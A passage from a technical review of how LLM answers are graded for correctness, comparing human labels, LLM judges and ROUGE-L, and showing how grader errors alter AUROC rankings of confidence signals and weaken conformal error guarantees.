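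These figures are mostly higher than those for the GPT-3.5 judge on Natural Questions, but the studies differ too much in their questions and methods for a direct comparison. The two lowest figures come from exams and law, where an answer can be partly right.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* found seven disagreements between the judge and the human labels in 200 answers, so the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 7 per cent. One of the authors, who was not a medical expert, labelled the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, which is good practice. The judge had accepted half of the sampled answers and rejected the other half, so the disagreement rate may not hold for a different mix.

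The same study compared the judge with a string-matching program on 128,613 answers to closed questions, which have a fixed set of possible answers. The two disagreed on 2,682 answers. A person reviewed 150 of these and agreed with the judge on 91.3 per cent of them. From this review, the study estimates that the judge is wrong on 0.18 per cent of closed questions. But the estimate assumes that the judge is right whenever it agrees with the program, so the true rate is higher if they share any errors.

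The video study has a weaker design because its annotators saw the judge's verdict before deciding whether it was right. People tend to go along with a suggested answer, which could inflate the agreement. The annotators agreed with the judge slightly more often than with each other (95.8 versus 93.7 per cent). Kappa was 0.91 in this check but only 0.61 in another sample from the same study, so the higher figure is not enough on its own.

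*AMA-Bench* gave its annotators the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and used a third person to settle disagreements. The LLM judge's labels differed from the human labels on 22 of 300 answers. The study also reports that the judge agreed with GPT-5.4, another LLM judge, on 92.8 per cent of the answers. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since two models can make the same mistake.

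In the exam study, the two people agreed with each other (kappa 0.82) more than the judge agreed with either of them (0.69 and 0.64). The judge was usually too lenient, marking a criterion as met when people did not. The 200 criteria came from 55 answers to 11 sub-questions, so a few unusual questions could have affected the result.

The legal judge was too strict. It rejected 10.8 per cent of all answers when people had accepted them, and accepted 0.9 per cent when people had rejected them. As a result, it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1 per cent, compared with 72.0 per cent according to people. One typical error was rejecting a factually correct answer that lacked detail.

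None of these five studies used TriviaQA, CoQA or Natural Questions. Ilia and Aziz did use TriviaQA, and found that two LLM judges, GPT-5.4-mini and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, matched human labels well. However, they checked only 100 answers from each answering model.

Judges can also misread refusals. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt with three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. This avoids counting "I don't know" as wrong, but the judge has to recognise when a model has declined to answer. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a person about this in 84 per cent of cases. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, it reported a refusal where the person saw none.

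### When the answer key conflicts with what the judge has learned

An LLM judge may fail to follow a reference answer that contradicts the judge's training data. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* with 13 LLM judges and questions from four datasets, including NQ-Open and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each question, they replaced the reference answer with a false one and wrote two answers to be graded, one matching the original reference and one matching the false reference. Each judge then graded both answers against each reference.

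The correct label in this test depends only on the key. With the false key, a judge that ignored the key and graded by the facts would get every label wrong, and a judge that rejected every answer would get half of them right. The table shows the percentage of correct labels when the false key was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

| Judge | NQ-Open, original key | NQ-Open, false key | SciQ, original key | SciQ, false key |
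|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6 | 64.2 | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.5 | 69.7 | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.7 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy also fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent on SciQ. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the false key. Accuracy hardly fell when the false key matched the answer the judge would have given, so the judges were able to follow the instructions. Adding worked examples, more detailed instructions or a request to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

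Lee, Hwang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their results suggest it is smaller in some newer models. GPT-5 lost less than 3 percentage points on every dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. Random replacements are also an extreme test. In one case, the false key for a question about a goalkeeper was the name of someone unconnected with football. Plausible false keys, which are more like the errors in real datasets, usually caused smaller drops. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, fell only from 96.3 to 92.8 per cent on NQ-Open.

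If a benchmark's key contains errors, two judges with the same prompt can therefore produce labels with different meanings. In the Hall of Fame example, a judge that follows the key rejects "Thomas Edison", while one that relies on its training may accept it. Accepting it would be correct, but would count as an error in a study whose human labellers followed the key.

### Judges without an answer key

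Without an answer key, the judge has to work out whether an answer is right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much harder this is than judging with a key. They used difficult problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, where a program can reliably check whether two expressions are equal. They measured each judge's agreement with that program using Scott's pi, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

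With the answer key, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without the key, so access to the key mattered far more than size. The researchers also graded answers by hand on two harder exam benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent judges with the key agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and judges without it did much worse. These results apply to questions specific enough to have one right answer, because the researchers filtered out the others.

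An answer key is less useful when a question has many correct answers. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, it is easier to look for a loop than to compare the drawing with a reference. A key is more useful for most trivia questions, because a grader who doesn't know the fact can still compare two names.

Letting judges withhold a verdict can make them more reliable when they have no answer key. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) introduces a two-step system for this. The judge first decides from memory, and the system accepts its verdict if a measure of uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the uncertainty is then above a second threshold, the judge abstains and the system flags the answer for a person to review.

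The system sets both thresholds on labelled answers, using the same Clopper-Pearson bound as COIN. The thresholds are meant to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit, with high probability. Searching many pairs of thresholds weakens the bound, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this.

The study tested judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It reports that the system kept errors within the limit and gave verdicts on many more answers than a judge with only one of the two steps. With an error limit of 20 per cent, the largest judge gave verdicts on about 45 per cent of the TriviaQA answers without a web search.

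The experiments did not use human labels. The researchers decided whether a verdict was right by comparing the original answer with the key, using exact match, token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, or another LLM judge. The measured error rate is therefore how often the judge disagreed with another grader. Under exact match, a judge that correctly accepts "The capital of France is Paris" would be marked wrong if the key was "Paris".

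## How labelling errors change which method looks best

A grader's mistakes affect a model's measured accuracy and can also change the AUROC of every confidence signal. Random errors make useful signals look worse than they are but, on average, don't change their order. If the grader tends to err on answers that a signal scores unusually high or low, a weak signal can get a higher AUROC than a strong one.

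### Random errors

Suppose a signal has a true AUROC of A, and a grader flips each label with probability p. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is then:

measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

A signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74 if 10 per cent of the labels are wrong and 0.68 if 20 per cent are. A useless signal scores 0.5 at any error rate, and at 50 per cent every signal scores 0.5 because the labels carry no information.

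The formula assumes that errors have nothing to do with the answer or its confidence score, that the grader errs equally often on correct and wrong answers, and that the sample is large. It also assumes equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which is rare in practice.

A more general formula handles unequal numbers. Let a be the share of "correct" labels that are accurate, and b the share of "wrong" labels that are accurate. AUROC compares an answer labelled "correct" with one labelled "wrong", and there are four possibilities for each pair.

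| What is true of the pair | How often | Chance that the answer labelled "correct" scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | ab | A |
| Both answers are correct | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Both answers are wrong | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Both labels are wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, a and b both equal 1 − p, and this becomes the first formula. Santilli and colleagues derive the same four terms and show that random errors preserve the order of the signals if ab > (1 − a)(1 − b), which simplifies to a + b > 1.

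Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the grader mislabels 10 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The grader labels 810 right answers and 10 wrong ones "correct", so a, the share of "correct" labels that are accurate, is 810/820, or 0.99. It labels 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones "wrong", so b, the same share for "wrong" labels, is only 0.5. A signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then score about 0.65, compared with 0.74 if the model got half the questions right. A fixed grader error rate therefore lowers the measured AUROC more as a model's accuracy rises above 50 per cent, because mislabelled right answers make up a growing share of the answers labelled "wrong".

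Random errors also shrink the gaps between signals. In the same example, a second signal with a true AUROC of 0.75 would score 0.62, so the gap would fall from 0.05 to about 0.02, and a researcher would need many more questions to detect it. On a small test, random errors can favour one signal by luck. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that this applies to LLM judges, which can label the same answer differently when rerun.

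### Errors that favour one signal

A hypothetical grader rejects long answers even when they are correct. The table shows six answers and two signals. Signal 1 depends mostly on length, while signal 2 perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Answer | Grader's label | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | "correct" | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Correct, short | "correct" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
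| Correct, long | "wrong" | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Correct, long | "wrong" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | "wrong" | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | "wrong" | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Pairing each of the four correct answers with each of the two wrong ones gives eight pairs. Signal 1 ranks the correct answer higher in four of them, for a true AUROC of 0.5, and signal 2 does so in all eight, for an AUROC of 1. The grader's labels also give eight pairs, but signal 1 ranks the answer labelled correct higher in all eight and signal 2 in only four. Two labelling errors have therefore swapped the AUROCs of a useless signal and a perfect one. If the grader's errors had been unrelated to the signals' scores, the general formula would give expected AUROCs of 0.5 for signal 1 and 0.75 for signal 2.

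Labelling errors make a signal look better than it is if it gives low confidence to correct answers that the grader rejects, or high confidence to wrong answers that the grader accepts. They make it look worse if it does the opposite. Adding test questions does not remove this bias, because the larger sample contains the same kind of error.

### Answer length as a shared bias

Santilli and colleagues found this kind of bias in real tests. They tested eight confidence signals on four datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA) with four open models of about 7 billion parameters, labelling the answers with each of seven graders in turn. Both the AUROCs and the ranking of the signals changed with the grader. The results for sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed the most.

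Answer length explains much of this. The prompt called for a complete sentence, and extra words usually lower both the sequence probability and the ROUGE-L score. A long correct answer is therefore likely to get low confidence and be labelled "wrong", which makes sequence probability look better at predicting correctness than it is.

To test this explanation, the researchers added two baselines that counted the tokens or characters in an answer. These counts were competitive with the signals being evaluated when the labels came from word-overlap or embedding graders, but ranked last when the labels came from an LLM judge or from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are factually consistent.

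The study also checked the graders against people. Four paid annotators labelled each of 450 answers, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. They saw the reference answer and decided whether the model's answer meant the same, and were told to ignore their own knowledge. The LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) and AlignScore agreed most closely with the annotators. ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1 came next. It accepts an answer that contains every word of the reference answer in the right order. Extra words do not lower the score, so a model could exploit it by listing several possible answers.

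The signals' rankings were also more stable across these three graders than across the others. This supports the recommendation to use LLM judges, but the evidence is indirect because Santilli and colleagues used the human labels to check the graders, not to rank the signals. All 450 answers also came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family as the judge.

Other shared biases may be harder to find. Rare words in an answer may lower both the model's confidence and the answer's overlap with the reference answer. If the same model produces the confidence signal, for example through P(True), and also judges correctness, the same error may lead it to give a false answer high confidence and then mark it correct. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the signal's AUROC, although they expect the effect to be limited because LLM judges make few errors.

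### ROUGE-L compared with an LLM judge

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much the choice between two popular graders matters. It covers two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The researchers labelled each answer once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, and counted refusals as wrong.

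The table shows AUROCs for two of the six combinations of model and dataset. Eigenscore measures how much a model's internal activations vary between sampled answers. Effective rank, a signal the researchers adapted for this study, measures how many independent directions an answer's activations spread over.

| Signal | Mistral on NQ-Open: ROUGE-L | Mistral on NQ-Open: LLM judge | Llama on TriviaQA: ROUGE-L | Llama on TriviaQA: LLM judge |
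|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Eigenscore | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

For Mistral on NQ-Open, the number of tokens in the answer is the best signal in the table with ROUGE-L labels, and semantic entropy is second from last. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy is the best. ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8 per cent of Mistral's answers, while the judge accepted 39.0 per cent, so ROUGE-L must have rejected at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted. Nearly all the answers that ROUGE-L accepted are short, so a signal can predict the ROUGE-L labels well by measuring length.

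The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* highlights a performance drop of 45.9 per cent, which is perplexity's fall in AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584 in the same test. That fall of 0.268 is 46 per cent of the final value but 31 per cent of the starting value, the usual basis for a percentage drop. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

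That case is also the most extreme among the signals the study set out to test. With Llama, length-normalised entropy scored higher with the LLM judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's on all three datasets, and perplexity and semantic entropy did so on TriviaQA. ROUGE-L therefore does not inflate every signal, as the paper's conclusions suggest. It mainly favours signals that track length, and it can make others look worse than they are. This can mislead researchers. Effective rank, for example, looked promising with ROUGE-L labels, but the researchers count it as a negative result because it did not do consistently well with the judge's labels.

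The figures above are for prompts without examples. The problem was smaller when the prompt included five short example questions and answers, which brought the models' answers closer in form to the reference answers. The average gap between the two graders' AUROCs shrank from 0.13 to 0.03 for Llama's effective rank and from 0.07 to 0.02 for Mistral's semantic entropy. Several of Mistral's other signals still scored much lower under the judge.

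Length carries some real information about correctness, since answers the judge labelled wrong tended to be longer. In the tests with example answers, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.71, close to semantic entropy's 0.73. Santilli and colleagues found length much less useful with an LLM judge, possibly because their prompt always asked for a full sentence, whereas the prompt here asked for the shortest possible answer. A long answer to a prompt that asks for a short one may mean that the model has no short answer to give.

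The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of length by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised an AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96 with no change in content. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers do not identify the signal or explain how they chose which sentences to repeat.

The case for trusting the LLM judge depends on a human check of 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Three volunteers, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, labelled each answer. The counts below match the published precision and recall.

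| | People accepted (130 answers) | People rejected (70 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L accepted | 30 | 3 |
| ROUGE-L rejected | 100 | 67 |
| LLM judge accepted | 106 | 3 |
| LLM judge rejected | 24 | 67 |

The judge agreed with people on 173 answers and ROUGE-L agreed with them on 97, so the judge was usually right when the two disagreed. These figures do not measure either grader's accuracy on the whole dataset, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the graders disagreed. The judge was fairly strict, rejecting 24 answers that people had accepted. If its errors were unrelated to the signals, the true AUROCs would be somewhat higher than those calculated from its labels.

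### Choosing a grader to flatter a method

Since the ranking depends on the grader, a researcher could pick a grader that makes a new method look good. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much this could help. They first made a reference ranking of 14 signals on question-answering tests, averaged over many LLM judges, and recorded how often each signal placed in the top three. They then searched for the grader and settings that raised each signal's rank the most.

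| Signal | In the top three, average of LLM judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Sequence probability | 38% | 69% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 13% | 50% |

A researcher free to choose the grader could make sequence probability appear to beat semantic entropy, and could make answer length do as well as semantic entropy did in the reference ranking. The experiment shows how far a researcher could skew the results, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so. A researcher could also get a flattering result by accident, by copying the grader from an earlier paper.

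Some settings make a grader almost meaningless. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts matching sequences of up to four words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used software gives a ROUGE-2 score of zero if the model's answer or the reference answer has fewer than two words, and a BLEU score of zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers are shorter than four words, so BLEU labels even a perfect answer "wrong" for most questions.

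They propose using several LLM judges with different prompts, computing each signal's AUROC separately with each judge's labels, and averaging the AUROCs. The study used models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with two prompts and two temperature settings. With one judge, the standard deviation of an AUROC was as high as 0.04, enough to change the order of closely matched signals. Using four judges halved it, and using more than about ten helped little further. All the judge calls for the study cost about $40.

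The standard deviation halves because the researchers simulated larger panels by drawing at random from the same 14 judge runs, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one. This standard deviation measures how much the judges differ from each other, not how far they are from human labels, which the study did not collect. Averaging reduces the effect of errors specific to one judge, but it cannot remove errors that all the judges share. It also cannot correct the bias towards 0.5, because an average of lowered AUROCs is still too low.

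Ielanskyi and colleagues also recommend tasks where a program can check the result exactly, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. This avoids most labelling errors, but the best signals for code may not be the best for trivia. In their experiments, no signal was best on every type of task.

### Rankings based on human labels

Ilia and Aziz ranked the signals using human labels, then checked how automatic graders changed the ranking. They used four open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three sets of 100 questions: one from TriviaQA, one of unambiguous questions from AmbigQA and one of its ambiguous questions. This gave 12 combinations of dataset and model, each with 100 labelled answers.

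The seven signals tested were sequence probability with and without length normalisation, entropy over wordings, semantic entropy, P(True), verbalised confidence and semantic confidence. Semantic confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that do not contradict the main answer.

According to the human labels, no signal was best in all 12 combinations. Verbalised confidence, P(True), semantic confidence and the two forms of sequence probability each came first in three, and semantic entropy in none. Entropy over wordings came last in nine. P(True) did much better here than in the comparisons by Farquhar and colleagues and Hamidieh and colleagues. The exact order is uncertain because, with 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.045.

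Ilia and Aziz called a grader good if its F1 was above 0.7, bad if it was below 0.3 and medium otherwise. F1 combines the share of a grader's accepted answers that people also accept with the share of people's accepted answers that the grader also accepts. The table shows how each type of grader changed the AUROC of the signals that ranked first, fourth and last by human label. It averages their results over the 12 combinations, or 11 for medium graders.

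| Rank by human label | AUROC with human labels | Change with good graders | Change with medium graders | Change with bad graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.67 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Last | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

With bad graders, the truly worst signals averaged an AUROC of 0.70, and the truly best averaged only 0.65. The truly best signal ranked 1.7 on average with good graders and 4.4 with bad ones. Ordering the seven signals at random would give it an average rank of 4.0, so bad graders gave no useful information about which signal was best.

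Random errors would lower the best signal's AUROC the most, because the fall is proportional to how far the AUROC is above 0.5. But the bad graders often raised the AUROCs of the worst signals, even when these were already above 0.5. If the labels are better than chance, random errors cannot do this on average, so the graders' errors must have depended on the same features of the answers as the signals did, or have favoured those signals by luck. Luck may explain some of the largest gains, since strict graders such as exact match can accept so few answers that the AUROC depends on a handful of them.

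Picking the best and worst of seven signals from 100 answers also exaggerates the difference between them, so a new set of labels would tend to bring them closer together. The same is true with good graders, but they changed the AUROCs much less. A second person labelled the same answers for two combinations, and the results were similar.

In four of the 12 combinations, bad graders raised the best signal's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.15. In three of those four, the best signal was a form of sequence probability. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, sequence probability also benefited from graders that penalise long answers.

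F1 distinguished good graders from bad ones but was less useful for choosing among the good ones. Ilia and Aziz compared each grader's ranking of the signals with the human ranking, giving more weight to the top places. Even graders with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 varied considerably in how well they reproduced the human ranking. F1 depends on the number of errors of each kind, but not on whether a signal gave the mislabelled answers high or low confidence.

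For example, GPT-5.4-mini and ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1 had a similar F1 when grading Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA. Ilia and Aziz plotted the confidence scores of the mislabelled answers, and the plots suggest that ROUGE-L's errors lower the measured performance of verbalised confidence more, while GPT-5.4-mini's errors lower that of sequence probability more. A researcher comparing those two signals could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the grader.

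They therefore recommend that researchers label a sample of answers by hand, rank the signals once with the human labels and once with the automatic labels, and compare the two rankings. In their experiments, 100 labelled answers were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. The check has to use the signals being compared, because a grader that is fair to one set of signals may be unfair to another.

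### Why a loose ROUGE-L cut-off did well

ROUGE-L's success in this example seems to contradict *The Illusion of Progress*, which calls it a poor substitute for human judgment, but the two studies used different cut-offs. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a 12-word sentence that correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813. If the reference answer is "1813", the sentence scores 0.15, which fails at a cut-off of 0.3 but passes at 0.1.

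When the reference answer is one word, a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.1 accepts most sentences that contain it. Ilia and Aziz gave their labellers a similar rule, which was to look for a reference answer inside the model's answer. ROUGE-L therefore agrees with people partly because of how the human label was defined. It might have agreed less with labellers who used a search engine to judge whether answers were true.

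The gap between ROUGE-L and the LLM judge also depended on the model and dataset. *The Illusion of Progress* includes the same model on TriviaQA, where ROUGE-L accepted 59 per cent of the answers even at a cut-off of 0.3, and the LLM judge accepted 71 per cent. The gap was far wider for Mistral on NQ-Open. Santilli and colleagues likewise found that the best cut-off for ROUGE-L varied between datasets and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. A low cut-off also accepts more wrong answers when the answer key has several words.

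## What an error guarantee means when the labels are imperfect

Conformal Alignment and similar methods limit the share of released answers that have a "wrong" label. The limit holds only for the kind of label used in calibration. If ROUGE-L produced the calibration labels, a 5 per cent target limits the share of released answers that fail the ROUGE-L rule, but people might reject a larger or smaller share.

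The guarantee requires the labels, as well as the answers, to be exchangeable. This can hold if the same software labels both the calibration answers and the new ones, but it fails if software labels the calibration answers and the aim is to limit how often people reject the new ones. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) makes the same point about drug discovery, where laboratory measurements stand in for a drug's true activity.

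The experiments on TriviaQA and CoQA could not have revealed such a failure, because Gui and colleagues used ROUGE-L to label the test answers too.

### How many released answers people would reject

Suppose a system releases R answers, and V of them have a "wrong" proxy label. People would accept A of those V answers. They would also reject M answers that the software passed. The number of released answers that people would reject is therefore V − A + M. Dividing by R and averaging over repeated batches gives:

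human-judged FDR = proxy FDR − E[A / max(R, 1)] + E[M / max(R, 1)]

The method keeps the proxy FDR at or below the target α, and A cannot be negative, so:

human-judged FDR ≤ α + E[M / max(R, 1)]

For example, suppose a system with a 5 per cent error target releases 200 answers. Ten have a "wrong" proxy label, which is exactly 5 per cent, but the software labelled another 12 correct that people would reject. People would therefore reject up to 22 answers, or 11 per cent. If they would accept six of the ten, the number falls to 16, or 8 per cent.

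The target does not limit M, which can be large relative to the number of answers released even if the grader rarely accepts wrong answers. Simple matching wrongly accepted only 1.1 per cent of the Natural Questions answers that Wang and colleagues checked. At that rate, it would wrongly accept 11 answers in a batch of 1,000. If the system released 200 answers from that batch, including all 11, M would be 5.5 per cent of the number released. This is plausible because a predictor trained on the grader's labels learns to give high scores to the kinds of answer the grader accepts.

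### A bound from research on treatment effects

Lu, Chi and Zhang (2026), in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions*, prove a bound for Conformal Alignment with proxy labels. Their models predict how much a treatment would change the outcome for people with given characteristics. Nobody can observe the error of such a prediction, because each person either gets the treatment or does not. The researchers estimate the error from recorded outcomes, subtract an estimate of the random noise, and label a prediction reliable if the result is below a chosen tolerance. Their bound is:

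FDR ≤ α + m × E[Δ]

Here the FDR is the expected share of selected predictions that are truly unreliable, and m is the number of new cases tested together. Δ is the share of calibration cases whose proxy label differs from its true label.

Each mislabelled calibration case changes the count of "wrong" cases in a conformal p-value by at most one, so no p-value changes by more than Δ. The chance that a new case is unreliable and has a p-value of t or less is therefore at most t + E[Δ], instead of at most t. The proof adds up this increase over all m cases.

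The bound becomes too loose to use when there are many new cases. If 1 per cent of the calibration labels are wrong and there are 100 new cases (m = 100), the extra term is 1, so the bound allows every selected case to be wrong. With 500 new questions, as in the TriviaQA experiments, keeping the extra term to 5 percentage points would require at most one wrong label in 10,000.

The factor m increases the bound so much because the proof allows for a system that selects only one case. If the system selects k cases, a rough version of the same argument gives an extra term of m × E[Δ] / k, which is the mislabelling rate divided by the share of cases selected. With 1 per cent of labels wrong and 200 of 500 answers released, this adds 2.5 percentage points to the bound. In simulations where Lu and colleagues knew the true effects, the FDR mostly stayed close to the target or below it, far below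 the formal bound.

Lu and colleagues expect the extra term to vanish if the calibration set is much larger than m² log m, which is about 1.6 million cases when m is 500. Their argument assumes that Δ shrinks as the data grow, which is plausible for treatment effects because the proxy is an estimate that improves with more data. But a grader with a fixed rule or prompt makes errors at the same rate however many answers it labels.

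### Why random errors lead to caution

The bound counts both kinds of labelling error, but the threshold becomes stricter when a correct calibration answer is labelled "wrong" and more lenient when a wrong answer is labelled "correct". Most high-scoring answers are correct, so random labelling errors among them mostly mark correct answers "wrong".

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this on a different task. An LLM judge chose the better of two responses, and its choice counted as correct if it matched a recorded human preference. The system accepted a choice only if the judge's uncertainty was below a threshold, set using a running total like LEC's. The researchers flipped up to 20 per cent of the calibration labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. The table shows averages over 500 random splits for Llama-3.1-70B, with an error target of 10 per cent.

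| Calibration labels flipped | RewardBench: error rate | RewardBench: choices accepted | Chatbot Arena: error rate | Chatbot Arena: choices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 58.4% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 64.6% | 5.6% | 33.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| 15% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The average error rate stayed within the target for all four judges on all three datasets. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, no judge had more than 0.4 per cent of its choices accepted.

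Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose a share e of the accepted choices is truly wrong, and random errors flip a share f of the labels. The share with a "wrong" label is then e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f. Setting this equal to the target α and solving for e gives the true error rate that the system will tolerate:

e = (α − f) / (1 − 2f)

If the target is 10 per cent, e is 5.6 per cent when 5 per cent of labels are flipped. The measured rates in the 12 combinations of judge and dataset ranged from 4.6 to 5.6 per cent. When 10 per cent of labels are flipped, e is zero, because a tenth of the accepted choices would be labelled wrong even if all of them were right. If more labels than that are flipped, any acceptances depend on luck in the calibration set.

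Badshah and colleagues call this the desirable way to fail, since the system abstains more but stays within its error limit. That is fair when labels are flipped at random, the only kind of label error they tested. Research on prediction sets, which are sets of answers meant to include the right one, also finds that the kind of error matters. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that noisy calibration labels usually make the sets more cautious than necessary, but describes exceptions where the noise is adversarial. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) allows for any kind of labelling error and finds that the sets can include the right answer more or less often than intended.

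### How a lenient grader breaks the limit

Suppose 100 calibration answers score above a threshold, and people would reject 15 of them. The grader marks three of those 15 as wrong and the other 12 as correct because they are fluent and plausible. The observed error rate is 3 per cent, which meets a 5 per cent target, but the true rate is 15 per cent. A larger calibration set would make the 3 per cent estimate more precise without correcting the grader's mistakes.

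Some graders accept wrong answers, as InstructGPT did in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. A strict word-overlap rule tends instead to reject correct answers, such as "Kit Kat Klub". With such a rule, people might reject fewer of the released answers than the target allows, but the system would also withhold many good ones. It is therefore more useful to know which kind of error a grader makes on high-scoring answers than to know its overall accuracy.

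### Calibrating on human labels

Defenders of Conformal Alignment can reply that these problems are not flaws in the theory. Gui and colleagues designed the method to work with any alignment criterion and describe the choice of criterion as an open problem. If people label the calibration answers and would judge new answers in the same way, the theorem limits the share of released answers that people would reject.

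The guarantee holds for any predictor, so only the calibration labels have to come from people. Researchers can train the predictor on cheap proxy labels.

*SCOPE* tests how many calibration labels are enough. With as few as 50, the average error rate stayed within the 10 per cent target. For Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena, the system accepted 43 per cent of choices with 50 labels, 56 per cent with 200 and 58 per cent with 1,000. If question answering needs a similar number, 200 labels would cost about $1,000 even at the physicians' price of $5 per answer.

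The reply settles the theoretical objection, but the existing results are still not about human judgment. Gui and colleagues measured the power to find TriviaQA and CoQA answers that pass the ROUGE-L rule, and this power could be higher or lower with human labels. Human labels contain mistakes too. By the formula above, if labellers make random mistakes on 5 per cent of answers, a system with a 5 per cent target would release almost nothing.

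### Auditing a sample

Researchers can also keep the proxy labels and have people check a random sample of the released answers. This measures the human-judged error rate without any assumption about the grader. To measure an error rate of about 5 per cent to within 2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, people would have to check about 460 answers. If the rate is too high, the researchers can tighten the threshold, but they then need a new sample to confirm that the change worked.

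*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM judges' outputs to choose which items people check. An item is more likely to be chosen if its human label is hard to predict from those outputs. Every item has some chance of being checked, and the method weights each human label by the inverse of that chance so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias the result.

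Gao and colleagues used their method to estimate how often a DeepSeek model agreed with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, which was about 62 per cent of the time. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. A conventional interval of that width needs only about 360 labels, but researchers must fix the sample size in advance. The new method's intervals remain valid even if researchers watch the results and stop when they like. In simulations, they also remained valid when the judges were biased or shared the same errors. But the method assumes that the human labels contain no mistakes.

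### Correcting for known grader error

A cheaper option is to measure a grader's error rates on a small set of human labels and use them to correct its results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of answers a judge accepts is generally a biased estimate of accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which dates from 1978:

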